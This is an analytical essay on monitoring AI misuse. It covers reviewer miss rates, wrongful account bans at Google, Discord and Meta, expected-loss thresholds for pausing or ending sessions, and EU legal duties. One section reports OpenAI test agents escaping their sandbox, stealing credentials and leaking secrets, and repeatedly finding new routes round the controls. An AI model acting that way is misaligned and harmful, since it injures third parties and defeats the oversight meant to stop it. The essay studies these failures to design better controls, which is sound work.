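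Reviewers who open every flag can still overlook misuse if they rarely see any. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them showing cancer, into a clinic's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during normal work, but 12% when they read the same images as a set in which half showed cancer.

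Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, found that varying the share of abnormal images between 2% and 28% had no significant effect on how well 14 observers ranked abnormal images above normal ones. But that ranking can stay the same while observers become more reluctant to report what they see.

In the running example, flags are correct about as rarely as the rarest tools appeared in the first experiment. The table uses that experiment's miss rates to show what could happen, although reading transcripts is a different task.

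| What reviewers receive | Cases per million sessions | Misuse sessions among them | Share of misuse that reviewers miss | Misuse sessions they find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every session with one flag | 10,089 | 90 (0.89%) | 30% | 63 |
| Only sessions with two independent flags | 181 | 81 (45%) | 7% | 75 |

The longer list contains nine more misuse sessions than the shorter one, but its reviewers find 12 fewer. The shorter list is better whenever reviewers miss more than about 16% of the misuse in the longer one.

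Wrongly dismissed flags also distort the operator's records. If reviewers clear 27 of the 90 true flags, 0.62% of the monitor's flags will appear correct instead of 0.89%. The operator might then give reviewers even less time for each flag. It can check how often reviewers miss misuse by adding known cases to the queue, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

In security operations, the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners for *99% False Positives*. Most of the alarms the practitioners called false had correctly detected unusual behaviour that had a legitimate explanation. Misuse reviewers may likewise lose patience with a monitor that works as designed, because a security researcher's legitimate session does contain attack code.

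O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead staff to assume the next alert is false too. They cite interviews with ten senior cybersecurity professionals who linked the volume of data to burnout. They suggest grading alerts from "gentle" to "code red" so that reviewers don't treat every flag as an emergency, but they did not test this proposal. The experiments above involved students, medical staff and air traffic controllers, so the size of the effect on people who review AI misuse flags could be quite different.

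### Users who fear a wrongful ban

On November 28, 2026, the developer Noah Dunnagan posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that it was a secondary account and that Google banned it while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* reports that Google's notice suggested a bot might have created the account. Google restored the account within a day.

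In a November 30 explanation that NDTV Profit printed in full, Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI use. Google said an automated system that looks for hijacked or abused accounts had raised a false alarm. In ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026), Dunnagan similarly said that he hadn't used the account for some time and that activating a trial offer seemed to have triggered fraud detection.

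Many developers had already concluded that they could lose their email by using Gemini, Google's AI model. In the same statement, Google said that it normally warns people who break the rules of Gemini or Antigravity and then disables only that service. It promised to reduce false alarms and, from December 1, to let more suspended users recover their accounts by text message. TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* reports that an engineer at Google DeepMind also said Google had revised Antigravity's terms so that a violation would lead only to suspension from Antigravity. But NDTV Profit points out that Google's general policy on generative AI still allows it to restrict a whole account in some circumstances after repeated violations.

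Not everyone accepted that AI use was irrelevant. TechRadar describes developers who said they had lost access after connecting Gemini subscriptions to outside tools. Google's explanation covers only Dunnagan's account, so it doesn't settle those complaints. Sharma reports that when another developer, Ed Andersen, described a payments freeze that cut off his advertising and YouTube income, readers thought he had lost his entire account.

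Some developers said they would avoid Gemini or keep it off their main accounts. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered a Google model again. These are anecdotes about intentions stated during a public argument, and they don't show how many people left.

Indirect evidence suggests that fear of monitoring changes lawful behaviour. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and the readers risked no ban. The study couldn't rule out every other cause of the fall, and it didn't examine how people respond to a mistaken suspension.

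Users who try to protect themselves may make the monitor less accurate. Some developers recommended opening a disposable account before trying a new Gemini model. Such an account has little history to show that its owner is legitimate, and Dunnagan believed that his account's inactivity had contributed to the false alarm. Suppose habits like this doubled the false-alarm rate in the running example from 1% to 2%. The likelihood ratio of a flag would fall from 90 to 45, and the posterior after two independent flags would fall from 44.8% to 16.8%. An operator acting on two flags would then be wrong about five times in six, up from a little over half the time.

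The fear also depends on what a ban takes away. Losing a Google account can mean losing email, photos and the ability to reset passwords elsewhere, which is far worse than the inconvenience of losing a coding assistant. If wrongly ending a session does 100 units of harm but wrongly closing a whole account does 2,000, the action threshold rises from 9.1% to 67%. Two flags would then justify cutting off the AI service but not the email. Google's stated approach therefore makes sense even if its monitor never improves, provided users believe Google will follow it.

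### Bans that outlast the review

Discord's case involves moderating a chat platform, not monitoring AI misuse, but it is relevant because the bans stayed in place even though the company's reviewers reached the right decision.

Users complained that Discord had banned them for posting chessboards, Minecraft inventories and other images of grids. Discord publicly admitted the error on July 7, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Discord's system compares uploads with known harmful material, and staff review each match. The system is supposed to pause the user's uploads during the review, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug stopped the system from lifting the ban after staff had cleared the user.

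Discord said the bug had affected about 8,200 accounts since May, plus another 200 in the weekend before the announcement. It said it had restored them all, though Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) mentions a community note on Discord's post that disputed this. The article also says Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected roughly 1 in 24,000. A company watching only its overall ban rate could easily miss such a small increase for two months.

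Human review took place, but the fault made it useless to the people it was supposed to protect and may have damaged confidence in review generally. The Windows Central writer found it hard to imagine a person looking at a Minecraft inventory and deciding to ban someone, although Discord said its staff had decided not to. An operator that wants users to trust its reviewers has to check that their decisions take effect.

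Complaints are also alarms, and most may be unfounded. In the first half of 2026, about one in nine appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded. Support staff who reject most appeals could become slow to notice a cluster of genuine ones. Discord admitted it should have caught the problem sooner but didn't say why it hadn't, so alert fatigue is only one possible explanation.

### Managers who hesitate

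A manager who orders a mistaken shutdown has to answer to customers, colleagues and perhaps lawyers, but someone who leaves a suspicious session running may face no questions, because nobody finds out about most misses.

The threshold formula shows how this could change a decision. In the running example, two independent flags justify ending a session. Suppose the manager also expects personal blame for a mistake, which he weighs like D extra units of harm. His threshold becomes

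p > (C + D) / (C + D + L)

With C at 100 and L at 1,000, he will refuse to act on two flags if D is above about 710. The evidence hasn't changed, but a wrongful ending now feels to him more than eight times as bad as it is for the user.

O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal reasons why an AI company might hesitate to intervene, and add that a cautious company may lose ground to competitors. A contract that guarantees a minimum uptime could also push a company to restore a dangerous model too early, so they recommend exceptions for emergencies. In one of their invented scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night, and the head of the security team shuts it down without waking the chief executive because the company's plan already allows it. With this authority in writing, the decision doesn't depend on how one person feels about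 the last mistake.

Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements of hesitation, and case histories from other fields provide only limited support. Barry Voight's *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz Volcano Catastrophe* (1990) examines why Colombian officials failed to evacuate the town of Armero before an eruption that killed about 23,000 people. It concludes that they were unwilling to accept the economic and political consequences of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Those officials feared a future false alarm, whereas managers are said to become hesitant after an earlier one. The case is also a single disaster, explained after the fact.

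### Wrongful bans and missed threats at Meta

An operator can make too many mistaken interventions and still be slow to act on a serious threat. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently, found signs of both problems at Instagram, though this case involves platform moderation rather than AI misuse monitoring.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, published on June 4, 2026, was the Board's first decision on a permanently disabled account. The account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist had to complain through employees she knew. Meta removed only an abusive post about her after the first complaint, then found the threats and disabled the account after the second.

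The Board agreed with the ban but criticised Meta's system of penalties. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each time it only stopped the user from broadcasting live. The Board doubted that this would deter someone who broke the rules in ordinary posts. Instagram had no suspension between these restrictions and a permanent ban. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a time, and said that a longer temporary suspension might sometimes be a proportionate response even to very serious violations.

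More than 750 people and organisations submitted comments that met the Board's terms. Many said Meta had disabled their accounts without an explanation they understood, and some said it had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they couldn't appeal. We can't estimate Meta's false-alarm rate from these comments, because the commenters chose to take part and the Board didn't verify their stories. But the comments do show that people who believe a ban was wrong may also lose trust in the process for correcting it.

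The Board suggests that reviewers may have failed to act on the threats because Meta gave them no specific guidance on which safety threats justify a permanent ban. It does not blame alert fatigue. The Board also criticises Meta's public rules, in which one page sets a 30-day restriction after five violations and another sets it after ten. With vague rules, one reviewer may ban a harmless user while another leaves a dangerous one alone.

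The Oversight Board is still examining a case that its *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced on December 2. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account over its name and a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, although the account had posted nothing else. Meta referred the case to the Board, citing the difficulty of judging a user's intentions from a profile.

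### Tolerance after a serious miss

A serious miss can make an institution more willing to intervene, despite complaints about false alarms. In November 2008, the British press reported how officials had failed to protect a toddler, Peter Connelly, from fatal abuse. Over the following year, applications to take children into care in England, one of the most severe interventions a government can make, rose by about a third. This rise doesn't show that the families involved were more willing to accept mistakes.

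Studies of tornado warnings reach different conclusions about how much false alarms affect the public's safety. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took protective action. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's recent false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The second result deserves more weight because deaths are a more reliable measure than what people say they do, although areas can differ in other ways that affect casualties.

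After a miss, an operator may become too tolerant of false alarms. Suppose managers fear blame for another miss as much as M extra units of harm. In the running example, they will end a session after a single flag once M exceeds about 10,100. They would then cut off about 10,000 legitimate users per million sessions, and the resulting complaints could push the threshold for ending a session back up.

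An operator under pressure from complaints might instead require a third independent flag before ending a session. Per million sessions, this would reduce the legitimate sessions ended from about 100 to 1, but also reduce the misuse sessions stopped from 81 to 73. Assuming that waiting for the third flag lets no extra harm through, the change is slightly beneficial with L at 1,000 and harmful with L above about 1,200. With L at 20,000, as in the earlier example of a rare catastrophe, it does about 150,000 units of net harm.

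The operator would notice the benefit immediately, because about 99 fewer people would have reason to complain, but it might never learn about the eight additional misuse sessions.

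## How can a policy put reversible steps before irreversible ones?

In most of the calculations so far, the operator could only end a session or let it run. An operator can also pause the session for review.

### Three choices in the running example

Suppose that pausing a session and having a person review it costs 2 units, which covers the user's wait and the reviewer's time. Suppose also that 5% of the harm from misuse still gets through, either because it happens before the pause takes hold or because the reviewer wrongly clears the session. If p is the probability of misuse, the expected losses are

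continue: 1,000 × p

pause: 2 + 50 × p

end: 100 × (1 − p)

Pausing is better than continuing when 2 + 50p is less than 1,000p, which means p is above 2 / 950, or 0.21%. Ending the session is better than pausing when 100(1 − p) is less than 2 + 50p, which means p is above 98 / 150, or 65%. Without the option to pause, a single threshold of 9.1% separates continuing from ending.

| Expected loss | One flag (p = 0.89%) | Two flags (p = 44.8%) | Three flags (p = 98.6%) |
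|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 8.9 | 448 | 986 |
| Pause and review | **2.4** | **24** | 51 |
| End the session | 99 | 55 | **1.4** |

One flag is now enough to act on, and two independent flags are no longer enough to end a session.

Across a million sessions, pausing every flagged session would prevent 85,500 units of harm and cause about 20,200, for a net gain of 65,300. Ending the same sessions would give a net loss of 909,900. If the operator has time to wait for a second independent flag, pausing only the 181 sessions that get one would give a net gain of about 76,600, compared with 71,000 for ending them. About 100 legitimate users in those sessions would wait for a review instead of losing their sessions.

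Pausing after one flag requires 10,089 reviews per million sessions. If reviewers are scarce, their time is worth more, so each pause costs more than 2. One flag justifies a pause only if the pause costs less than about 8.5.

### Slow reviews and leaky pauses

Let k be the cost of a pause and u the share of the harm that gets through. The operator should

continue below k / ((1 − u) × L)

end the session above (C − k) / (C + u × L)

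and pause in between.

| Pause | Cost (k) | Harm that gets through (u) | Continue below | End above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 5% | 0.21% | 65% |
| Slow review | 20 | 5% | 2.1% | 53% |
| Very slow review | 50 | 5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| Leaky pause | 2 | 20% | 0.25% | 33% |
| Very leaky pause | 2 | 50% | 0.4% | 16% |
| Slow and very leaky | 20 | 50% | 4% | 13% |

A slow review narrows the range of misuse probabilities that justify a pause, raising the lower boundary and lowering the upper one. One flag is then no longer enough to justify a pause. If some harm leaks through during the pause, the main effect is to lower the upper boundary, because the leak matters most when misuse is likely. With a 20% leak, two flags justify ending the session immediately. The pause stops being useful when the boundaries meet, at a 9.1% probability of misuse. This happens if the pause causes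 a loss of 86 units or if 98% of the harm gets through.

Misuse that reviewers miss adds to the leak, and how much they miss depends on what else is in the queue. At the miss rates from the previous section's visual search experiment, reviewers would miss 30% of the misuse if every flagged session went into a single queue. The upper boundary would then fall to about 25%, and the operator should end sessions with two flags without waiting for a review. If those sessions had their own queue and reviewers missed 7%, the boundary would be 58%, and pausing the sessions would still be better than ending them. Separate queues can therefore make a pause worthwhile for the stronger signals.

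### When no reviewer answers in time

Any policy that relies on review needs a default for when nobody has decided by the deadline. The operator can set it to stop the session or let it continue.

Suppose reviewers fail to answer one case in five. If unanswered sessions continue, the expected loss from a pause becomes 2 + 240p, because a fifth of the misuse goes ahead. If the operator ends unanswered sessions, it becomes 22 + 20p, because a fifth of the legitimate users lose their sessions. The defaults narrow the middle range from opposite ends:

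| Default on timeout | Continue below | Pause between | End above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.26% | 0.26% and 29% | 29% |
| Stop | 2.2% | 2.2% and 65% | 65% |

With the continue default, pausing makes sense after one flag but not after two, and with the stop default the reverse is true. But the operator can choose the default according to the number of flags. Once the review has failed, the only options are to continue or stop, so the 9.1% threshold applies again. The operator should then let a session with one flag continue and stop a session with two. This mixed rule keeps nearly the whole range, from 0.26% to 65%.

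A policy can also stop a session after a timeout without ending it. If the operator can keep the session paused until morning for a further loss of 10 units, doing so is better than continuing whenever the probability of misuse is above 1%. After one flag, the probability is slightly below that.

Stopping a session when no reviewer responds in time makes sense if the potential harm is fast and permanent and the operator can save the work. It also makes sense if misusers can cause reviews to time out. Someone who knows that sessions continue without a response could flood the review queue from throwaway accounts and start the real attack while the reviewers are busy.

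Letting an agent continue by default suits weak alarms, harm that the operator can undo later, and jobs that are dangerous to interrupt, such as moving a hospital's records. Attackers can also exploit a policy of stopping by default, because planting suspicious text on a web page that many agents read might halt all of them at once.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the response procedure the company adopted afterward. Monitors read the models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts page security, safety and research staff at any hour. If those staff can't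 conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) limits the second half of the rule to the most severe alerts, though in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) it appears to cover all alerts.

If "conclusively" means 99% sure, the rule has responders pause whenever the probability of misuse is above 1%. That makes sense if missing a real case is at least 99 times as bad as a mistaken pause. This ratio is plausible here because the monitoring covers training runs, tests and OpenAI's own coding agents, so a mistaken pause wastes the company's time and computing power but no customer loses access.

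Under OpenAI's published rule, a test stops if the people paged respond but are unsure, and continues if nobody responds. OpenAI says it is still working on infrastructure that would end a test when responders don't answer quickly. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which it repeated in a letter to two members of the US Congress on September 2, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

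The incident timeline gives some idea of how much the rule could help. On July 19, a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the alert concerned unusual requests to an identity system, and staff only later connected it to the test, so they might not have known at 12:33 which runs to pause. OpenAI is now building a tool that halts runs by type of workload, agent or test.

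At other times, half an hour would have been too long. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35, obtained internal data from it at 04:38, and had posted the company's credentials on a shared message board by 05:04. Responders paged when the file was uploaded could have followed the rule and still acted too late to prevent this.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to respond, but OpenAI made this estimate after using what it learned from the same incident to improve the monitors. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being honest, and Fortune cites research showing that it sometimes isn't.

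The argument for automatic shutdown in severe cases is speed. An automatic system that acts within seconds lets less harm through, but it also acts on every false alarm. An automatic pause that saves the work is therefore much easier to justify as a first step than a shutdown that doesn't.

### Holding back only irreversible actions

An operator can also let an agent keep working but hold its irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. Suppose this harms a legitimate user by only 0.5 units, because most of the work continues, but lets through 10% of the harm from misuse. Holding these actions is then the best response when the probability of misuse is between 0.06% and 3%, and a full pause is better from 3% to 65%. The operator would hold irreversible actions after one flag and pause the session after two.

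*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to each tool call an agent proposes. The system estimates how likely the call is to be wrong and how much harm it would do if so, and classes it as read-only, reversible, possible to compensate for, or irreversible. It then picks the response with the lowest expected total of remaining harm, computing power and interruption to a person. The three-way policy above uses the same kind of sum for whole sessions.

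The researchers tested CASEL in a simulation, without real agents or tools. In each of 20 repetitions, 6,000 simulated runs took 20 actions each, of which 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. An automatic check left 42% of errors in place, a trial run in a copy of the environment left 15%, and human approval left 4%. Trial runs were possible only for reversible changes, and human approval only for high-stakes irreversible ones. The simulation compared several rules for deciding which actions to check:

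| Priority for checking | Runs with a seriously harmful error | Runs with no errors | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Most likely to be wrong | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Most harmful if wrong | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Probability times harm | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

All the rules that checked anything used the same amount of computing power. CASEL halved the share of runs with serious harm compared with the rule that checks the least certain actions. It did slightly worse on that measure than the rule that multiplies probability by harm, but it sent about 30% fewer actions to human reviewers, which matters if they are scarce.

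The paper attributes most of the benefit to matching the response to an action's reversibility, because serious harm rose to 15.5% of runs when the researchers removed this feature. But that version could use only the automatic check, the weakest of the three responses. The increase is therefore better evidence for the value of trial runs and human approval than for the value of knowing which actions are irreversible.

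Another version of the simulation set a risk budget for the whole run. Once the agent had used up its budget, the system checked actions it would otherwise have let through. This raised the share of runs with serious harm to 11.8%, because the system directed its effort at low-risk actions late in the run. An operator limiting total risk over a long agent session could make the same mistake.

These results depend on assumed figures for how well each response works. Making every response half as effective raised the share of runs with serious harm to 21%. The simulated errors were also ordinary mistakes, whereas someone misusing an AI may choose actions that look reversible. For example, reading a file leaves it unchanged, but once a thief has learned what it contains, the disclosure can't be undone.

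### A response that fits several explanations

Finding out what is wrong can use up the time or resources needed to fix it. *Distinguish or Homogenize* (Guo and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a rescue robot in a mine with 14% of its battery left. The air contains either methane or smoke, and the robot's sensors can't distinguish them. The robot can use 6% of the battery to test the air, or the same 6% to open the ventilation doors, which clears the air in both cases and makes the test unnecessary. It can't do both and still reach the surface.

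A flagged AI agent presents a similar choice, because the misuser may be its owner or whoever wrote a web page it has read. Suspending the owner's account is appropriate only if the owner is the misuser. Blocking the agent's outgoing messages and saving its state is reasonable in either case, and it leaves time to find out who the misuser is.

Guo and Wang prove a lower limit on the evidence needed to tell two explanations apart. The limit is lower when there is a higher chance of reaching a state where one response suits both explanations. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, a 40% chance of reaching such a state lowers the limit by about 71%, and an 80% chance lowers it to zero. Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee success.

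They also built a planner that looks a few steps ahead and rejects any plan with more than a 10% estimated chance of failure under any still-plausible explanation. Among the remaining plans, it chooses the one with the best worst-case chance of success. If no plan passes, it uses a fallback that is acceptable under every still-plausible explanation. If no such fallback exists, it takes the least risky option.

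The researchers tested the planner in two simulations, one of computer services with a hidden fault and one of a robot with hidden damage. Each simulation had one version with fixed conditions and one in which resources could suddenly drop. In all four versions, the planner did at least as well as the best competing method that stayed within the 10% limit. Its advantage ranged from 0.007 to 0.35 on a worst-case success score between 0 and 1.

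In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the actions that made one response suit several faults with actions that used the same amount of resources but didn't have that effect. The score fell by 0.12 to 0.34, exactly as much as when they removed the original actions, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more actions to try. Removing the fallback raised the worst-case failure rate to between 36% and 63%. Methods that concentrated on diagnosis failed 25% to 40% of the time when resources could drop, because they had too little left for the recovery.

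In the robot test, the planner also did better when it tracked battery and time separately instead of tracking only whichever was lower. An operator's reviewer hours and its customers' patience aren't interchangeable either. However, the simulated faults came from a known list and didn't react to the planner, while a misuser may have a plan that isn't on the operator's list.

### Keeping an intervention that works

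A pause button can still operate after it has stopped being useful. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) gives the example of a group of delivery agents. At first, every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Later, some agents learn to store old routes and others learn to repair broken connections, so deliveries to the region continue when the supervisor withholds routes again. No agent has broken a rule, and the usual performance measures haven't shown a problem.

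Han and Boyle propose that after every change to the system, at least one authorised intervention should keep the risk of the prohibited effect below a set limit while preserving a set level of service. A total shutdown doesn't count, because it preserves no service. In the delivery example, the supervisor could add a gate that requires current permission for every dispatch, and test it before the old control stops working. The supervisor would also carry over any restrictions already in force. Han and Boyle suggest recording what each control blocks, which assumptions it relies on and which changes should trigger a new test.

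The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, but the OpenAI incident is an example of the problem it describes. When agents' activity crashed an internal software service in early July, staff rebuilt it, removed exposed credentials and blocked a known route to administrator access. The rebuilt service came online on July 6, and the agents' first three attempts to reach the internet through it failed. Cybersecurity tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had found another way to reach the internet.

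Han and Boyle argue that stopping needs less evidence than restarting. They suggest separating the right to stop from the right to restart, so that staff can impose a limited emergency restriction at once, but lifting it requires new evidence and independent approval. OpenAI says it is setting clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

In the running example, this asymmetry depends on the loss from a longer halt. The operator pauses a session after one flag, when the probability of misuse is 0.89%. If a first review lowers that to 0.5%, and a second would again mean a loss of 2 units and let 5% of the harm through, the operator should keep the session paused and look again. But if no further review is possible and the only alternative is to end the session, the operator should let the user continue at any probability below 9.1%, even without new evidence. A research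 run can usually wait longer, but if a customer has a deadline tonight, requiring independent approval could turn a mistaken pause into a lost session.

### Scope, saved work and expiry dates

An operator should usually start with the narrowest restriction that would work. Suppose a customer has 20 agents running and a monitor flags one. If pausing an agent loses 2 units of value, pausing the flagged one is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above 0.21%. Pausing all 20 loses 40 units and is worthwhile only above 4.2%. One flag is enough evidence to pause the flagged agent but not all 20.

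Some tools already offer these levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Google's promise to disable only the misused service follows the same principle.

However, a narrow restriction can fail to contain misuse. Stopping one of the agents in the Hugging Face incident would have achieved little after it had shared credentials with the others. Evidence that agents or accounts are working together is a good reason to start with a wider halt.

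The pause in the example does little harm because the user's work survives. If one pause in ten destroyed a legitimate user's work, at a loss of 100 units, the lower boundary would rise from 0.21% to about 1.25%, and one flag would no longer be enough to justify a pause. The operator therefore needs to save the agent's state reliably and avoid stopping between two steps that belong together, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. The logs should be kept where the agent can't change them, since reviewers will rely on them.

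An expiry date limits the harm from a restriction that everyone has forgotten. Suppose a suspension that ends after a few days does 20 units of harm to a legitimate user, compared with 100 for a permanent one. Half of the misusers wait and try again, so it prevents 500 units of harm from misuse instead of 1,000. The action threshold is then 20 / (20 + 500), or 3.8%, compared with 9.1% for the permanent suspension. Expiry restores access unless someone intervenes, so it suits restrictions based on weak evidence. When the evidence is strong, the date should prompt a review instead of restoring access automatically.

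### Appeals and drills

An appeal is useful only if it can lead to a different decision. The person hearing it should therefore have the authority to reverse the original decision and new information, such as the user's explanation, but should not see the monitor's original score.

Good appeals can also lower the probability of misuse at which the operator should act. Suppose every wrongly suspended user appeals, and reviewers restore 90% of them after each has lost 20 units. The average loss from a wrongful suspension falls from 100 units to 28. If reviewers also wrongly restore 7% of misusers, who then do all the harm they intended, the action threshold falls from 9.1% to 2.9%. Many innocent users never appeal, so the real threshold would be higher. An operator shouldn't lower its threshold until it has measured how quickly people regain access.

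The operator also needs to practise these steps. A useful drill would send a test alert at three in the morning, then check whether somebody answers, whether the agent stops, and whether its work resumes intact. Testing the last step might have exposed the Discord bug that kept users banned after reviewers had cleared them. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its security controls work, but an operator would need separate drills for its staff.

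Repeated tests can reveal failures that a single test would miss. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time and missed the same 20 every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### Duties under EU law

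European Union law requires some companies to follow parts of this design. The Digital Services Act covers online intermediaries. It places extra duties on hosting services, which store information for users, and further duties on online platforms, which also spread that information to the public. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk.

| Provision | Who it applies to | What it requires |
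|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 14(4) | All intermediary services | Enforce terms of use proportionately, with regard for users' rights |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting services | Give reasons for a restriction |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Online platforms, generally excluding micro and small businesses | Handle complaints and reverse unjustified decisions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Allow people to oversee and stop the system |

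In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 17 applies when a provider suspends or terminates an account, or all or part of a service, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. If the provider has the user's contact details, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the day the restriction begins. A pause could count as a partial suspension, so an operator that wants to avoid alerting a suspect may have less freedom than the security advice in the first section assumes. Article 15 also requires larger intermediaries to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year.

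Article 20 requires platforms to reverse a decision without undue delay when a complaint shows that the user's conduct doesn't warrant it. Platforms can't decide complaints by automated means alone, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Verfassungsblog (2024), a website on constitutional law, argues that this allows staff to supervise the system without examining each complaint. On that reading, the law doesn't guarantee that a person will review a user's complaint.

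An online copy of the *Digital Services Act* lists Article 23, on measures and protection against misuse, in the same section as Article 20, so it too applies to online platforms. It is less clear how far these rules apply to AI services. A private chat assistant may count as a hosting service because it stores users' messages, but it probably isn't an online platform unless it also makes their content public.

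The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can, as appropriate and proportionate, halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Most general chat assistants wouldn't fall under this article merely because somebody might misuse them. Where it does apply, an abrupt shutdown that leaves a dangerous job half finished wouldn't be enough. The article sets no time limit for the overseer to act and doesn't specify what should happen if no overseer is present.
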